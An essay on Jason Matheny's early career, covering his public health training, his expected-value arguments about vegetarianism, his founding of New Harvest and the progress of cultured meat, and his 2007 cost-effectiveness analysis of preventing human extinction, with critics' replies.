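# Jason Matheny's early career: public health, cultured meat and the study of human extinction

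## Public health training and early writing on ethics, to 2005

Jason Matheny is an American national security specialist who became president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation based in California, in July 2022. He came to the subject of human extinction from public health and animal ethics, not from defence, and published on it before he held any government post.

His career up to that point, in outline:

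- 1996: BA in art history, University of Chicago
- 2003: MBA, Duke University
- 2004: Master of Public Health, Johns Hopkins University; founds New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells in a vessel instead of taken from a slaughtered animal)
- 2007: publishes "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis*
- 2009: after a brief spell at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, joins the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies

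### The price of a year of life

Matheny planned to become an architect. In a talk to effective altruists, who try to use evidence and arithmetic to decide where their money or careers will do the most good, Matheny (2017) said he changed his mind after reading the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993, which was about health. He had picked up a stray copy shortly after graduating, and had never before met an argument about how cheaply one could save a life. He learned from the report that health programmes could save millions of lives for less than about $1,000 each, and that the best programmes achieved far more per dollar than the worst.

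Such figures come from cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares projects by their cost per unit of benefit. The unit can be a death averted or a life-year (one year of life lived by one person), but neither helps a planner compare a disease that kills with one that blinds. The 1993 report introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) for this purpose. It measures the health lost to early death and illness combined. In a simplified example, someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 DALYs, and someone who lives 10 years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses 2. A programme that prevents both losses averts 32 DALYs, and dividing its cost by 32 gives a cost per DALY that can be compared with other programmes. The 1993 calculation also adjusted for age and time, according to the Office of Health Economics' *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?*.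 The adjustment for time, called discounting, gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives.

Nobody had previously assessed the world's burden of disease region by region in this way. The Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996) called the DALY a major methodological advance, but expected people to argue over it and adjust it. The advice that came with the DALY was that governments in poor countries should spend less on advanced hospital care and more on a package of public health measures and essential clinical services.

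*Intervention Cost-Effectiveness*, by Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles, describes a Harvard study of 185 life-saving measures in the United States. Together they cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years, at about $36,000 per life-year. Spending the same money on the more cost-effective measures could have saved another 636,000 life-years, lowering the average cost to about $17,000. The World Bank described anything under $100 per life-year as highly cost-effective in a poor country. At $100 per life-year, $1 million saves 10,000 life-years, compared with about 28 at the American average.

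Part of that second gap comes from comparing a rich country with poor ones, where cheap cures had not yet reached everyone who needed them (a six-month course of tuberculosis drugs cost as little as $10). The doubling within the United States doesn't have this problem and is large enough to make the point. Laxminarayan and colleagues call the $100 benchmark arbitrary, admit that much of the underlying data is weak, and tell readers to look at an estimate's order of magnitude rather than the exact number. They also think a health ministry may reasonably want to help patients with malaria and patients with Parkinson's disease, even though a comparison on cost alone might lead it to spend nothing on Parkinson's until it had dealt with malaria completely.

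### India, and a virus made in a laboratory

*Future fillet*, Schonwald's 2009 profile for the University of Chicago's alumni magazine, describes a different route into public health, through moral philosophy. In college Matheny read Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher best known for arguing that people with means should give part of their income to charity and that animal suffering counts morally. By Schonwald's account, Singer argued for giving 5 or 10 percent of income, and Matheny committed himself to giving 60 to 80 percent. Singer, as a utilitarian, judges acts by their consequences for the welfare of everyone they affect. Matheny also read the founders of utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. This reading and an internship at the Seva Foundation in Berkeley led him to the public health programme at Johns Hopkins. During his second year there he spent six months in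 India evaluating Avahan, an HIV-prevention project funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. On that trip he visited a poultry farm outside Delhi, which led him towards New Harvest.

The two accounts are compatible, since a reader of Singer is the kind of person who might change careers after seeing a table of costs per life saved. They agree less about what came next. In his 2017 talk, Matheny said that he worked for several years on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia, and then changed careers again in 2002 because of an experiment with poliovirus.

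That year a team under Eckard Wimmer at the State University of New York reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from published genetic information, without a natural sample of the virus. Nelson (2019) recounts in *Engineered pathogens* that this was the first time anyone had built a live virus in this way. Wimmer later said he did it partly to show that biological weapons no longer depended on access to natural pathogens. Vaccines against polio already existed, but Matheny and most of his colleagues feared that someone would use the same technology to bring back smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse than any virus found in nature. Scientists did reconstruct the 1918 virus for research in 2005, and Nelson notes that the work was controversial. According to Matheny, these fears led him to move from naturally occurring disease to defences against engineered threats,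 and from there to FHI and the government.

The dates complicate Matheny's later account, though. Schonwald puts the visit to the poultry farm in October 2003, so Matheny was in India evaluating HIV prevention a year after the change he describes. He finished his public health degree and started a cultured-meat charity in 2004, and he published several papers about animals between 2002 and 2005. This doesn't make his account false, since people often begin to worry about one thing while still busy with another, and a short careers talk for young people can't cover every detour. But the account simplifies the record and leaves out cultured meat, although he names animal welfare as one of three fields in which he has some background.

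### One purchase among millions

Matheny's way of reasoning is easiest to see in his papers on animals. The earliest addresses an objection to vegetarianism that does not depend on whether farming is cruel. According to this objection, a customer who buys a chicken does no harm, because they are one of millions and no farm manager will notice the purchase and raise another bird in response.

In *Expected utility, contributory causation, and vegetarianism* (2002), Matheny replied that this argument leads to the wrong decision even if its facts are right. Shoppers cannot know what a purchase will cause, so they can only judge it by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

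If shops reordered chickens in lots of 1,000, for example, one purchase in every 1,000 would trigger an order for 1,000 birds and the other 999 would change nothing. A customer who does not know where the count stands would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken would be an order for one chicken (1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1). The lot size does not affect this result, because a larger lot makes the order bigger and the chance of triggering it proportionally smaller.

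Matheny made the case with a puzzle borrowed from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the loss of a single bean, yet all of them go hungry. Glover divided the total harm by the number of bandits. Matheny objected that this misdescribes who caused the harm, since only the bandits whose bean makes a bowl's loss noticeable make any difference. Before the raid, however, no bandit can know whether he will make a difference, and his expected harm is one hungry villager, the same result as Glover's.

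An adapted version of the paper applies this to meat, using an example in which 200 million consumers each eat 50 animals a year and farmers change their output only in steps of a billion animals. Each consumer has a 1 in 20 million chance of triggering a step, so the expected effect of a year's meat is again 50 animals. Matheny allowed an exception for buyers who can tell that their purchase is harmless because they know both the size of the step and the exact current count, but hardly anyone knows both.

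Singer had already made the core of this argument in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980). He conceded to his critics that one vegetarian more or less may have no effect on how many animals farmers raise, but answered that a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is worth as much as the certainty of sparing ten. Matheny's addition was mostly an argument that utilitarians have to decide by expected consequences because they cannot know the actual ones. In 2005, Singer's collection *In Defense of Animals: The Second Wave* opened with a chapter by Matheny on utilitarianism and animals.

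Critics have questioned whether one person's purchases affect how much meat farms produce. Chartier (2006), in *On the threshold argument against consumer meat purchases*, found the argument not entirely sound in theory but still relevant to decisions under uncertainty. Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, is much more critical. He argues that real supply chains have waste and slack at every stage, which absorb small changes in demand before they reach farmers. His main example is American beef, where ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and capital allow and accept whatever price the feedlot offers. When conditions worsen, they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Those who graze cattle on government land fill their permits to the maximum, because holding a permit makes little sense otherwise. Budolfson concludes that the expected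 effect of one person's purchases on production is essentially zero, even over a lifetime. He concedes that the mechanisms are harder to see in other kinds of meat, where single companies control more of the chain.

In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* (2020), Norcross answers that a very small chance is not the same as no chance. If demand for chicken collapsed, producers would not keep raising billions of birds, so there must be points at which falling demand cuts production, even if those points are blurred. Slack may mean that it takes 50,000 people to cause the cut that 10,000 should have caused, in which case forgoing one chicken spares a fifth of a chicken. For the sake of argument, Norcross then supposes that it spares only a twentieth. A factory chicken lives for about six weeks, and a twentieth of that is two days of suffering, which he thinks still far outweighs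 the pleasure of a meal.

Matheny and Budolfson disagree about how far production can be expected to fall when one person forgoes one animal. Matheny calculates a fall of exactly one animal because he assumes that farmers eventually cut output by as much as customers cut their purchases. Budolfson gives good reasons to doubt that assumption. His case for a figure near zero is weaker, because large changes in demand do affect production and are made up of small ones, and a shopper would need some reason to think that production is currently unresponsive to small changes. Both argue from how markets work rather than from measurements, so the true figure remains unsettled. Matheny's conclusion can hold if the figure is well below one, but not if it is zero.

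Norcross ends by recalling a physicist who assured a television interviewer that a new particle collider had no more than a one in ten million chance of destroying the Earth. With seven billion people alive, that chance would mean 700 expected deaths, not counting anyone who might have been born later. People who know the subject have since told Norcross that the physicist's figure was wildly wrong. Matheny's 2007 paper on extinction relies on the same kind of multiplication.

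### Whether farming does animals a favour

A second line of argument, about animals that do not exist yet, first appears in *Least harm* (2003), Matheny's reply to Steven Davis. Davis had claimed that a diet including meat from grazing animals would kill fewer animals than a vegetarian one, because growing crops kills so many animals in the fields. Matheny answered that Davis should have compared deaths per person fed instead of total deaths. He also argued that Davis had ignored how the animals lived and had left out those that a given use of land prevents from ever existing. With these corrections, Matheny argued, Davis's own reasoning favours vegetarianism.

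Two years later, Matheny and Kai Chan wrote about the uncounted, unborn animals in *Human diets and animal welfare* (2005). The paper argues against an old defence of meat called the "logic of the larder", which holds that we do farm animals a favour by eating them, since they would never have lived without demand for meat. Henry Salt wrote about it under that name in 1914, according to the EA Forum's *Logic of the larder*. Matheny and Chan replied that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, so creating them does them no favour. Other farm animals may have decent lives, but they keep a significant number of wild animals from existing. Even if neither point held, the resources used for animal products could bring a much greater number of animals into existence in some other way. This last argument accepts the premise that it is good to create lives worth living, and uses it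 to argue against eating meat.

The paper's result depends on which animals one counts. Carl Shulman reviewed the paper on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, in 2013 and reported that if only birds and mammals count, eating chicken increases the number of animals alive, while eating other meats reduces it. If reptiles, amphibians and other cold-blooded vertebrates also count, eating chicken reduces the number too. Shulman found the ecology behind this plausible. Farmland produces about 650 grams of plant carbon per square metre a year, compared with 1,250 for temperate forest and 2,000 for tropical rainforest. Clearing forest to grow feed therefore leaves less for wild animals to eat, though ploughing up grassland makes little difference. Weighting animals by the size of their nervous systems could reverse the result again, if one also assumes that small invertebrates feel nothing.

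He mainly objected to the assumption, which Matheny and Chan needed throughout, that the lives of wild animals are worth living. Some animal advocates believe the opposite, because so many wild animals die soon after birth. If they are right, farming that destroys habitat prevents more misery than it causes, which revives the larder argument in a different form. Shulman himself was agnostic on the question, but he pointed out that several advocates he knew believed wild lives were not worth living and still promoted vegan diets as the most cost-effective charity available, even though their own view implied that the immediate effect would be to increase suffering.

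## Cultured meat and New Harvest, 2003 to 2013

In October 2003, Matheny toured a poultry farm outside Delhi that kept thousands of birds in cramped metal sheds. He had seen factory farms before, but India's diet had been mainly vegetarian for centuries. As he travelled, he noticed more such farms, and restaurants full of people eating chicken. At home he looked up the statistics. Schonwald reports that poultry consumption in India had doubled in five years, and that demand for meat in China was doubling every ten years. At that rate, Chinese demand would grow 32-fold in 50 years. Matheny considered the land, water and fuel this growth would require and decided that it could not last.

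Few trends continue at that pace for 50 years, but he was right about the direction. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking said in 2026 that the world's annual meat production had risen by about 105 million tonnes over roughly the previous 20 years.

### A light bulb for meat

Matheny had already published arguments against eating meat, but he doubted that arguments would change enough minds in time. Only 1 or 2 percent of Americans were vegetarian, and he saw no measurable effect from appeals to health, the environment or the treatment of animals. He preferred an idea from a 2001 lecture series on the energy crisis at Berkeley, which was to give people more efficient cars instead of asking them to drive less. "What we needed was the compact fluorescent light bulb for meat production," he told Schonwald. Compact fluorescent bulbs, which were then replacing incandescent ones, gave the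 same light for less electricity, so people had a reason to buy them even if they didn't care about the climate.

The comparison makes the task look easier than it was. Shops already sold the bulb in 2003, and it paid for itself in lower electricity bills. Cultured meat was not yet a product, and it would have to match ordinary meat on taste and price before people would switch to it without persuasion. Gidon Eshel, a geophysicist whom Schonwald consulted, rejected the premise that people crave meat too strongly to change their diet.

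Matheny first looked at substitutes made from soy, fungus and algae. He hoped they would one day copy meat perfectly but feared they would fall short. Large companies were already spending millions on plant-based versions. Then he read about an experiment funded by NASA, which wanted food for astronauts on long missions. Morris Benjaminson and his team had cut pieces of muscle from goldfish and kept them in nutrient broth for a week. The pieces' surface area grew by 5 to 14 percent, or by 79 percent when the team added loose goldfish muscle cells.

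Matheny had no training in tissue growth. He found about two dozen papers on the subject and wrote to more than 60 of the scientists they cited, asking whether anyone could test the technique as a way of making food. Three who replied offered to write a paper with him: the tissue engineer Vladimir Mironov, the cell biologist Pieter Edelman and the animal scientist Douglas McFarland. The journal *Tissue Engineering* published their paper in 2005.

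### The process on paper

A longer draft of the paper, *In vitro cultured meat production* by Edelman, McFarland and colleagues, goes through the process in detail. In outline, a producer would:

1. Take muscle precursor cells from an animal. Mature muscle fibres hardly divide and embryonic stem cells are difficult to steer towards muscle, so the best candidates were myoblasts, which form muscle in the embryo, and satellite cells, which do so after birth.
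2. Feed the cells a growth medium, a broth of nutrients and growth factors (proteins that prompt cells to multiply or mature).
3. Grow them in a bioreactor, a vessel with controlled conditions, on thin sheets or tiny beads. These cells multiply only when attached to a surface.
4. Change the mix of growth factors so that the cells stop dividing and fuse into fibres.
5. Stretch the fibres, as movement does in a living animal. A machine could pull the sheets every ten minutes or so. Edible beads could do the same job by swelling and shrinking with small changes in temperature or acidity.
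6. Harvest the fibres and process them into something like a hamburger or sausage.

According to the paper, a single cell whose descendants could double 75 times might in theory supply the world's meat for a year. Seventy-five doublings give about 4 × 10²² cells, which would weigh nearly 200 million tonnes if each cell weighed 5 billionths of a gram. This calculation does not include the cost of feeding the cells.

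Edelman and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. Cells die if they are more than half a millimetre from a supply of nutrients, so without blood vessels the method could make mince but not steak. The usual growth medium contained serum from the blood of unborn calves, and producers would need a cheap replacement. McFarland had already grown turkey cells without serum, but nobody had an affordable medium for food production. Engineers had scaled up the rotating bioreactors used in such research to only three litres. Edelman and colleagues wrote in the draft that, in theory, going up to industrial size should not affect the physics of the system.

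One specialist estimated that meat made with the technology of 2004 would cost about $5 million per kilogram. The co-authors expected mass production to cut this by orders of magnitude, but still considered initial cost probably the biggest obstacle. They thought cultured meat was impractical in the short term, except perhaps in space. They compared it to computers and freeze-dried food, which were first used in space and defence, when they were too expensive for anyone else. The draft also suggests growing meat in bunkers for survivors of a nuclear or biological attack.

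### Dutch money and a public tasting

New Harvest had no staff and operated from Matheny's flat in Baltimore. Its greatest early success was in the Netherlands, where the government spent about 2 million euros on a cultured meat research project from 2005 to 2009.

Accounts differ on how the contact came about. In Schonwald's account, Dutch officials heard of the *Tissue Engineering* paper while it was under peer review and invited Matheny to discuss it at a meeting. He did not know that a scientist had already asked them to fund laboratory work on the same idea. A few months later Henk Haagsman, a professor at Utrecht University, e-mailed him to say his team had received the money. In New Harvest's *Convincing the world to take cultured meat seriously*, the contact began at a Dutch conference on protein foods in 2004, where Matheny advised the agriculture minister on funding the research.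 A press release from the time, reprinted in Universe Today's *Artificial Meat Could Be Grown on a Large Scale*, names Haagsman among the scientists who started New Harvest with Matheny, which complicates both accounts.

Matheny could have met the minister in 2004 and the officials later, so the two versions may describe different meetings. Both indicate that the Dutch were interested before he arrived. Schonwald mentions the pending proposal, and New Harvest credits Willem van Eelen, who held a Dutch patent on the general method, with already bringing the idea to the government's attention. Matheny probably helped an existing proposal win approval, which is a smaller achievement than persuading a government from scratch but still a large one for an unpaid campaigner.

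The project did not produce a marketable food. Datar (2010) reviewed the proposed methods for growing meat, including the one from 2005, and found that nobody had tested any of them. The project did bring in Mark Post, a professor of vascular physiology at Maastricht University. In 2010, the family foundation of Google co-founder Sergey Brin asked New Harvest which laboratories to support, and New Harvest directed it to Post.

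Post presented a beef burger in London in August 2013. According to an article reposted by the website CPIF, he spent six weeks growing 20,000 muscle fibres, which then had to be removed from their trays by hand. *A conversation with Isha Datar* (2015), interview notes by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts Brin's contribution at around 1 million euros, though nobody outside the project knew the exact sum. Datar thought the burger proved that cultured meat needed no new science and had become "only an engineering problem".

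New Harvest also commissioned an environmental study from Hanna Tuomisto, then at Oxford, who published it with Joost Teixeira de Mattos in 2011 as *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat Production*. The study was a life-cycle assessment, which adds up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes from raw materials onwards. No factory existed to measure, so they modelled one that fed its cells on cyanobacteria, microbes that grow by photosynthesis. They estimated that a tonne of cultured meat would take 26 to 33 gigajoules of energy and emit greenhouse gases equivalent to about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Compared with European farming, emissions would be 78 to 96 percent lower, land use 99 percent lower and water use 82 to 96 percent lower. Energy use would be 7 to 45 percent lower, except that poultry used less energy than cultured meat.

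Matheny had always meant to leave New Harvest once cultured meat was viable, but he left earlier. By 2009 his attention was turning to catastrophic risk, according to Business for Good Podcast's *From Cultivated Meat to National Security* (2023). He had run New Harvest on nights and weekends for almost a decade when Isha Datar became its executive director and first employee in January 2013, on a salary of $30,000.

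### The forecast of 2009

In January 2009 Matheny told Schonwald that consumers would be able to buy a minced cultured meat product in five to ten years, or between 2014 and 2019. Experts were divided. Michael Jacobson, who had led a consumer group, had called it silly even to conjecture about something so distant, while Raphael Lee, a surgeon who cultured tissue, thought it "very possible".

Matheny also said that the Dutch team could already make a burger for thousands of dollars a pound. Four years later, Post's burger cost 250,000 euros for 142 grams, or about 800,000 euros a pound. That is around a hundred times Matheny's figure, though the comparison is a little unfair because the cost of Post's burger included two years of development.

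Matheny's predicted date was closer, about two years too early if a few portions in a restaurant count as "available to consumers". In 2016, in the middle of the forecast period, companies were still serving cultured meat only to guests. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls sharing a chicken nugget that year and guesses that the meal cost $15,000. Singapore became the first country to approve a sale in December 2020, and the United States followed in 2023.

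Matheny also hoped that cultured meat would challenge livestock farming and eventually replace it, but this has not begun to happen. Mother Jones' *Culture Wars* (2025) found the product at only a handful of high-end restaurants. Brodsky (2026), in *Lab-Grown Meat*, describes a novelty on limited sale in a few countries, with prices approaching those of organic meat but still too high for many shoppers. She also cites a survey in which 35 percent of meat-eaters and 55 percent of vegetarians would not taste it. The vegetarians' refusal matters less, because Matheny's plan depended on meat-eaters. He also promised that the meat would have the fat profile of salmon or an avocado, but one analysis that Brodsky mentions found more fat and cholesterol than in conventional meat, and less protein, though it tested only one company's product.

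Some of the delay is political, which the light-bulb comparison did not allow for. In 2024 Florida became the first US state to ban the manufacture and sale of cultured meat (National Agricultural Law Center, *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*). Upside Foods, whose chicken has federal approval, challenged the law, but in March 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it. The judge compared the law to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law, *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal*, 2026). Other states have passed bans over the objections of some ranchers (Scott-Reid, *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, 2025). The European Union had approved no cultured meat by September 2026. Britain will continue to make its own safety assessments under a deal with the EU (Astley, *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and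 precision fermentation*, 2026).

Cultured meat is banned in some places, but it remains rare even where it is legal, and the larger dispute is about cost. David Humbird, a chemical engineer, modelled full-size factories in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021) and estimated costs of $37 per kilogram with one production method and $51 with another, before processing into food. He challenged the assumption in the 2005 work that size would make no difference. Animal cells grow slowly, stirring easily damages them, and their own waste inhibits their growth, which limits vessel size and cell density. The buildings needed to keep out bacteria are expensive, as are pure amino acids and growth factors. Humbird thought displacing farmed meat would require both cheaper media and more efficient cells, and that even together these would not be enough.

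Friedrich, a prominent advocate of meat alternatives, replies that the pessimists' view is out of date. Mosa Meat, the company Post co-founded, announced in December 2025 that it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000 since the first burger. Friedrich calculates that this comes to about 8 euros a pound, or 18 euros per kilogram, roughly half of Humbird's lower figure. He also cites a colleague who reviewed cost studies from five companies and believes all five could match the price of ordinary meat if they had commercial-scale factories. These are the companies' own figures, and most of Humbird's objections concern whether such factories are feasible. Still, a fall from well over a million euros per kilogram to tens of euros is what the 2005 co-authors meant by orders of magnitude, and it makes it hard to argue that affordable cultured meat is impossible.

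Money for such factories is scarce. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) reports that investment peaked in 2021, when companies making alternative proteins of all kinds raised more than $5 billion, and has since dried up. Datar has complained of "exaggerations, lies, and broken promises" in the industry, according to the Business for Good Podcast, although she still thinks the technology can work.

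The growth medium also determines whether cultured meat is better for the climate than beef. In *Environmental impacts of cultured meat* (2023), Risner and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, assumed that producers would have to purify their ingredients to pharmaceutical standards. On that assumption, a kilogram of cultured meat would warm the climate 4 to 25 times as much as a kilogram of beef. With food-grade ingredients, its effect would range from 80 percent less than beef's to 26 percent more. The large savings Tuomisto estimated therefore depend on cells thriving on a cheap, lightly processed feed, which researchers are still trying to develop. The 2026 review *Exploring ethical, sustainable and effective foetal bovine serum alternatives* covers experiments with whey protein and albumin made by yeast.

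Even so, by the reasoning Matheny had applied to buying a single chicken, a small chance of changing how the world produces meat could justify a part-time project like New Harvest, whose grant to Haagsman in 2007 was only $7,000. A harder question is which meat the technology would replace, because a cow yields far more meat than a chicken, so replacing a tonne of beef spares far fewer animals. By 2015, Datar told Open Philanthropy, most researchers were working on beef because chicken is already cheap and energy-efficient, but it was chicken farming that had alarmed Matheny in India.

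## The 2007 paper on preventing human extinction

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, a ten-page paper published in *Risk Analysis* in October 2007, applies the cost-effectiveness methods of public health to events that could kill everyone. He had searched two research databases and found almost nothing by economists or social scientists on the cost of making extinction less likely. In the paper's opening, he wondered whether this was because people thought extinction was impossible or inevitable, because it seemed minor beside the problems economists usually study, or because the philosophical difficulties had put them off.

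In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner proposed that spending to prevent a disaster should equal its cost multiplied by its probability. For extinction, this requires putting a price on all of humanity. *The case of the menacing asteroid*, published in *Resources*, notes that this is not a simple calculation. Matheny avoided the problem by calculating the cost per expected life-year saved, which readers could compare with the cost of saving a life-year through ordinary medicine.

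### Hazards and guesses

Matheny began with hazards that could end humanity within the century: nuclear war, an asteroid or comet, a volcanic eruption, a nearby exploding star, runaway climate change, an engineered microbe, or a physics experiment gone wrong. Of the risks that already existed, he thought bioterrorism might be the most severe, since engineering a virus takes less knowledge than building a nuclear weapon and a virus spreads by itself. He mentioned self-improving computers in a single clause, among technologies he considered further off.

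He then collected published guesses about the odds of human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded FHI and later cited Matheny's paper, thought it misguided to put the risk of extinction below 25 percent. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent over five centuries, and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed 10 percent over one century. Matheny warned that such numbers are subjective and deserve scepticism. He added that prevention could be worth paying for even if the true odds were several orders of magnitude lower.

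He was right to be wary. Rees was writing about the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying, and the Stern Review assumed its figure in order to set a discount rate. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh attributes the uncertainty to the fact that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

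The evidence on natural hazards is better. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. No such record exists for engineered microbes, which may be why Matheny used asteroids for his worked example even though he thought bioterrorism was the greater danger.

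He proposed defences against particular hazards, and also refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then repopulate the planet. A small refuge would save almost nobody alive today, so nearly all its value lies in the people born afterwards.

### The difference between 99 and 100 percent

Matheny's case for counting future people draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the greater loss lay between the second and the third, although it seems to lie between the first and the second, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Matheny also cited the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had estimated in 1983 that extinction would prevent about 500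 trillion future lives. Sagan concluded that it would be about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

Matheny's own figures support a similar conclusion. He assumed a population of 10 billion and another 1.6 million years of human history. If each victim had about 30 years left to live, killing 99 percent of people would eliminate roughly 300 billion life-years. Killing the remaining 1 percent would eliminate 16 quadrillion, more than 50,000 times as many, provided the survivors would otherwise have rebuilt the population fairly quickly.

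Some people reject the moral side of this argument. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes an opposing view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now living, and is therefore not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone.

The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant Parfit's ethics and question his demography. They ask whether a population would really recover, and find that the answer depends on why people have children:

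- **Social norms:** If norms determine family size, survivors of a catastrophe that kills half the population will go on having families of the same size. The population will stay at half of what it would have been.
- **Wages:** In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility, a smaller workforce earns higher wages, so time spent raising children costs more. With standard values in the model, any catastrophe that kills more than about 13 percent of people, short of extinction, causes a proportionally larger loss in the long run.
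- **Natural resources:** In the Malthusian model, where resources limit the population, survivors have more to share and raise larger families until numbers recover.

Without recovery, a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would also remove 99 percent of future people. Extinction would remove only the other 1 percent, so most of Parfit's gap disappears. Asteroids make this problem worse because they also destroy factories and farmland. In a summary of the version published as a book chapter in 2025, Alexandrie explains that if people, capital and natural resources all shrink in the same proportion, none of the three models predicts recovery, because each survivor is as rich as before and has no new reason to have more children.

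This is a good objection to the claim that preventing extinction must come before preventing smaller disasters, but it doesn't change what Matheny's asteroid defence would cost per life-year. It also relies on a strong assumption drawn from models of modern family life, that a population cut to 1 percent of its former size would keep the same habits for hundreds of thousands of years in a nearly empty world. Alexandrie and Eden themselves advise caution about their estimates and accept that Malthusian conditions might return.

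### Whether later lives count for less

Discounting could still make future lives count for almost nothing. At 5 percent a year, one life today would count as much as nearly 300 million lives 400 years from now. Economists usually justify discounting by people's preference for having good things sooner. Matheny replied that this preference describes how people treat their own money and does not show that a life matters less because it comes later.

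Another justification for discounting the future is that our descendants will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. Matheny accepted this reasoning for money but not for existence, which is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Alexandrie and Eden make the same distinction, noting that someone can discount future consumption without discounting future welfare.

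Matheny argued that an analyst should include the risk of extinction directly in the expected value. The best argument for discounting is that humanity may not be around to enjoy the benefit, but discounting as well would count that risk twice. He also checked what a constant discount rate implies. If a rate of 1 percent stands for a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even Rees's estimate of 50-50 odds for the century works out at less than 1 percent a year, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit for natural risks is less than a hundredth of a percent a year.

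### The $2.50 life-year

The asteroid calculation has four steps:

1. Humanity survives another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a steady population of 10 billion. Extinction now would therefore cost 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years.
2. The chance that an asteroid causes extinction this century is one in a million, so the expected loss is 16 billion life-years.
3. A system to find and deflect asteroids halves the risk and saves 8 billion expected life-years.
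4. The system costs $20 billion, or $2.50 per life-year.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) repeats the figure of $2.50 per life-year but gives the cost of the system as $1 billion. That must be a slip, because $1 billion for 8 billion life-years is about 12 cents each.

At $2.50 per life-year, asteroid defence appears to cost one-fortieth of the World Bank's $100 benchmark for poor countries. But the result depends heavily on how much of the future one counts. With Matheny's other assumptions fixed, the cost per life-year is $4 million divided by the number of years counted. A constant discount rate of 1 percent gives an endless future the same weight as 100 undiscounted years (1 ÷ 0.01), and a rate of 5 percent gives it the weight of 20.

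| Assumption about the future | Years that count | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, humanity lasts 1.6 million years | 1.6 million | $2.50 |
| Discount rate that declines over time | about 29,000 | $140 |
| No discounting, humanity lasts 1,000 years | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| Constant discount rate of 1 percent | 100 | $40,000 |
| Constant discount rate of 5 percent | 20 | $200,000 |

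At a discount rate of 1 percent, asteroid defence costs about as much per life-year as the average American measure in the Harvard study, and at 5 percent it costs several times more. Someone who accepts Matheny's astronomy and engineering can therefore still reject his conclusion by applying the rates that governments commonly use.

The estimate of 1.6 million years is also open to doubt. When the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the paper on his blog in November 2008, one reader asked how the lifespans of other species could predict that of a species that controls its environment and may settle space. The objection could raise or lower the estimate, but the conclusion holds even if humanity's future is much shorter. If humanity lasted only 14,000 more years, the cost would be about $290.

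Another reader, Carlo Graziani, was harsher. In the comments on Schneier's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he called the argument a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God's existence however unlikely it is. He thought Matheny had replaced the infinite reward with an infinite loss, so that we would have to act on any fantasy about the end of the world. But Matheny's loss is finite, so the probability still matters. If the chance of an impact were one in a trillion, his system would cost $2.5 million per life-year, and no health planner would fund it. Scientists can also estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the record of past impacts. Graziani's complaint that Matheny had combined guesses "uncontaminated by any actual data" is stronger against the estimates for total extinction risk, where there is no comparable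 record.

The figure of $2.50 per life-year is the cost of halving the asteroid risk once, so it doesn't justify spending everything on asteroid defence. If every further $20 billion halved the remaining risk, the second halving would cost $5 per life-year, the third $10 and the seventeenth more than $160,000. Defences against other dangers would become more cost-effective long before that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that ordinary health spending probably lowers the risk of extinction too, and that it is occasionally very cost-effective, as in the eradication of smallpox for less than $300 million.

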